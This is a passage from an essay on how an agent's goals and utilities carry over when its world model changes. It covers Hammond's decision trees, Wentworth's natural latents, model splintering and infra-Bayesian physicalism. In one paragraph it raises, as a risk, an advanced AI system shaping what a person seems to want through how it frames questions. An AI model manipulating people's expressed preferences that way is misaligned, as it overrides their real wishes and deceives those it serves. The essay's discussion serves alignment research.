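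Growing awareness also undermines two of the tests for such a change. An assessor can ask an agent how it expects its valuations to move, or whether it approves of a piece of thinking, but the agent can answer only if it can list the possible results. As Pettigrew notes, nobody can consider how they would respond to a specific new possibility without becoming aware of it.

### Utilities for possibilities nobody had considered

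Hammond also deals with utilities. He represents decisions as trees whose branches are choices and chance events, with a consequence at the end of each complete path. Real agents work with trees that are too small. Hammond "enlivens" such a tree by inserting a new event into a branch. Either nothing unforeseen happens and the agent continues along the old branch, or something unforeseen diverts it onto a new one.

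If the agent has credence η that it will be diverted, the branch is worth

(1 − η) × value of the old continuation + η × value of the new one.

Suppose an agent values one plan at 10 and a second at 9. If it now gives credence 0.2 to the first plan leading to an outcome it had not foreseen, worth 4, that plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The agent switches to the second plan, even though it values all the old consequences as it did before.

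If the agent can't describe the new branch in detail, it cuts the branch short and assigns it an estimate of the expected utility of whatever lies beyond. Chess programs do something similar with positions they can't analyse to the end. An agent may also miss a branch even when it knows all the rules, as can happen in chess. Kramnik, playing against the program Deep Fritz, planned a line of play that overlooked an immediate checkmate. In Hammond's terms, his tree lacked a branch that the program's tree contained.

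Hammond uses lotteries to give a new consequence a utility, as the assessor did to measure the value of $200. The utilities of two old consequences stay fixed, say at 0 for a bad one and 1 for a good one. If the agent is indifferent between getting the good one for certain and an even chance of the new one or the bad one, the new consequence has utility 2. A utility assigned this way can lie outside the old range, unlike one produced by de Blanc's method.

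Hammond's method keeps the old utilities the same by design. He extends the old function to new consequences but doesn't argue that an agent could never have reason to revise it. The agent also has to rank the new lotteries itself before the method can turn its preferences into numbers. Hammond acknowledges that a richer idea of rationality would require some justification for the agent's utilities and estimates, which his theory does not provide.

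His version of reverse Bayesianism is easier to defend than the one Mahtani criticised. It requires the old probabilities to return when you suppose that the unforeseen event doesn't happen. In the shower example, you might give the landlord, Bob and the other tenant 1/3 each. If you then suppose it isn't the other tenant, the landlord and Bob each return to 1/2, and so does "a tenant". The two kinds of liberal present a different problem, because the agent has split an old possibility rather than added one outside the old list.

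Hammond's approach can also redescribe an apparent change of desire as growth in the agent's decision tree. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Decision theorists usually say that his tastes change when the song begins. Hammond instead describes a tree that grows in stages as the sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about dangers and options he had not considered. Both descriptions fit the choice to be tied up. The growing tree explains how Odysseus learned of that option, but it doesn't by itself explain why he would steer towards the Sirens if he were free.

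### Finding what the goal refers to

Splitting and adding leave most of the old model intact, but when the basic entities change, the agent must first work out what, if anything, its goal refers to. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth traces the difficulty to latent variables, the parts of a model that an agent infers rather than observes directly. People see patterns of light, infer trees, cars and other people, and care about the things they infer. They also care about how those things really are. For example, someone who wants a missing friend to be happy doesn't just want to believe that the friend is happy.

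Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to be truly happy and not just seem so. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish. Wentworth presents this as a problem for an AI system that tries to help a person. The system's predictions may be wrong if it reasons with the person's model, but a better model may not include the things the person cares about. An agent that has revised its own model faces the same problem with the goals it had before the revision.

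Wentworth doesn't think the problem always has a solution, since nothing real corresponds to a ghost or a perpetual motion machine. But even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns that idea into a theorem. A latent variable mediates between two observations, such as measurements of two separate parts of a gas, if one observation gives no further information about the other once the variable's value is known. It is redundant if each observation alone is enough to determine it. A natural latent has both properties. Temperature is a natural latent in a gas at equilibrium, because every part has the same temperature, and the detailed state of one part gives no further information about another once the temperature is known.

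Now suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to the observations, and each has a latent variable that mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The argument is short:

- Any information that the two observations share must pass through Bob's variable, because his mediates between them. If each observation alone determines Alice's variable, then her variable is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it.
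- Bob could also choose one of the observations itself as his variable, since an observation trivially mediates between itself and the other. Alice's variable is therefore safe only if each observation alone determines it.

Let Alice be the agent with the old model and Bob the same agent with the new one. The theorem then shows when a goal will carry over. De Blanc's agent wanted a certain temperature. If temperature is a natural latent, any new model that meets the theorem's conditions determines it, so the agent can keep its goal even if the new model contains no atoms.

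The result also holds approximately. Suppose an agent cares which side a biased coin favours, and then adopts a model that contains the coin's exact bias. Unless the coin is nearly fair, two batches of 1,000 tosses will almost always favour the same side, so the favoured side is very nearly redundant. The bias mediates between the batches, so an agent that knows the bias can almost always work out the favoured side.

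The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. The old and new models must agree on the probabilities of the observations, but people often replace a theory because its predictions were wrong. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about some observations, so the theorem may still apply in a limited range, such as where general relativity and Newton's theory give almost the same results. They also note that a natural latent doesn't always exist. Even if "carbon" carries over perfectly, the theorem shows only that the new model still determines what is carbon, not whether the agent should value carbon-13 less.

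Demski and Garrabrant give an informal reason for optimism. They suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level descriptions of the world, so people can keep their values when physicists change their minds about the lower levels. They also ask what happens to values when the high-level description itself changes radically, as when someone stops believing in ghosts, but they have no answer.

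Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the wider problem of concepts losing their clear meaning when an agent moves from one imperfect model to another. An agent that has no idea what its new utilities should be can still notice that "carbon" no longer refers to a single thing and, as a precaution, seek guidance before it acts on the difference.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to avoid translating goals between models by defining them in terms that every model shares. Each of their agent's hypotheses covers both computations and physical states, and different hypotheses may describe the physical states completely differently. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out. A goal about computations can therefore keep its meaning when the physics changes. If an agent wants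 a certain process of thought to take place, the definition of its goal is the same whether atoms or quantum fields carry out that process.

The theory has to represent uncertainty with sets of probability distributions instead of the usual single distribution, because with a single distribution the transform would imply that nearly every program is always running.

Its main drawback is a restriction called the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make an outcome worse, so the agent can't want a computation not to run. The restriction is severe because it excludes many goals that people have. Most people, for example, would rather that certain experiences, such as extreme suffering, never happened, and a goal of this kind cannot express that wish directly. In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy names the principle as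 the main caveat to her solution. A goal such as getting carbon for its own sake would also have to become a goal about computations, and it is not obvious how.

The natural latents theorem lets an agent keep an ordinary concept, but only if the concept and the new model meet the theorem's conditions. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism allows far more variation in the physics but restricts the goal much more.

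### A translation to find or a choice to make

On one view, every change of model has a correct translation, and the agent only has to find it. The temperature example supports this. People measured temperature long before they knew what it was, and when physicists explained it by the movement of particles, nobody had to decide again whether to keep their house warm. They had learned more about something they already cared about. If all cases were like this, finding the translation would be another calculation, and the agent's utility function would stay fixed, as it does for Lipman's box.

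On the opposite view, the agent must make a new choice because its old preferences never covered the new distinctions. The isotope example supports this, at least for an agent that values carbon for its own sake. Both sets of utilities reproduce the old value of an ordinary atom, and more thought about the old goal would not reveal which set the agent "really" had. Someone who cared about the happiness of ghosts has even less guidance. They might drop the wish, transfer it to the memory of the dead, or care more about the living.

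A defender of translation could answer that the simplest rule is to ignore every new distinction until the agent has a reason to care about it, which gives both isotopes a utility of 1. This is a useful default because an outsider can check whether the agent has followed it, and the agent cannot use a new distinction as a pretext for wanting something else. But the pill example shows that it is only a default. The agent's other goals, such as staying alive, may give it a reason to care about a new distinction, and ignoring the distinction would then defeat what the agent wants.

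Letting the agent choose is also risky, especially if someone else asks the question. Demski and Garrabrant compare an advanced system trying to help a person to an adult trying to help a toddler. The toddler's picture of the world may make no sense to the adult, and the adult may notice that they could make the toddler seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way. A choice that depends so much on how someone presents the options is weak evidence of what the agent originally wanted.

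An agent can also have preferences about how to handle a change of model. One person might want their values to follow the best available science, while another might want to keep their old concepts as far as possible. A general method that imposed the same correspondence between old and new models on both people would override one person's preference. This suggests that a designer should specify both the agent's goal and how the agent should revise it. However, the instructions for revision raise the same problem, since they also use terms that a later model may split or abandon.

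The translation view seems right when the new model still determines the old concept and the agent doesn't care about the finer distinctions. If it does care about them, its other goals may determine how to carry this one over. In the remaining cases the agent must choose, and two agents with the same old model, credences and utilities could choose differently without either abandoning its goal.

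Not every way of assigning new utilities would keep the old goal, though. Suppose the agent had valued a carbon atom and a silicon atom at 1 each. After learning about isotopes, it still values silicon at 1, but values carbon-12 and carbon-13 at 2 each. Whatever credences it has about the isotopes, the expected utility of a carbon atom is now 2, so splitting carbon into two kinds does not explain why the agent now prefers carbon to silicon.
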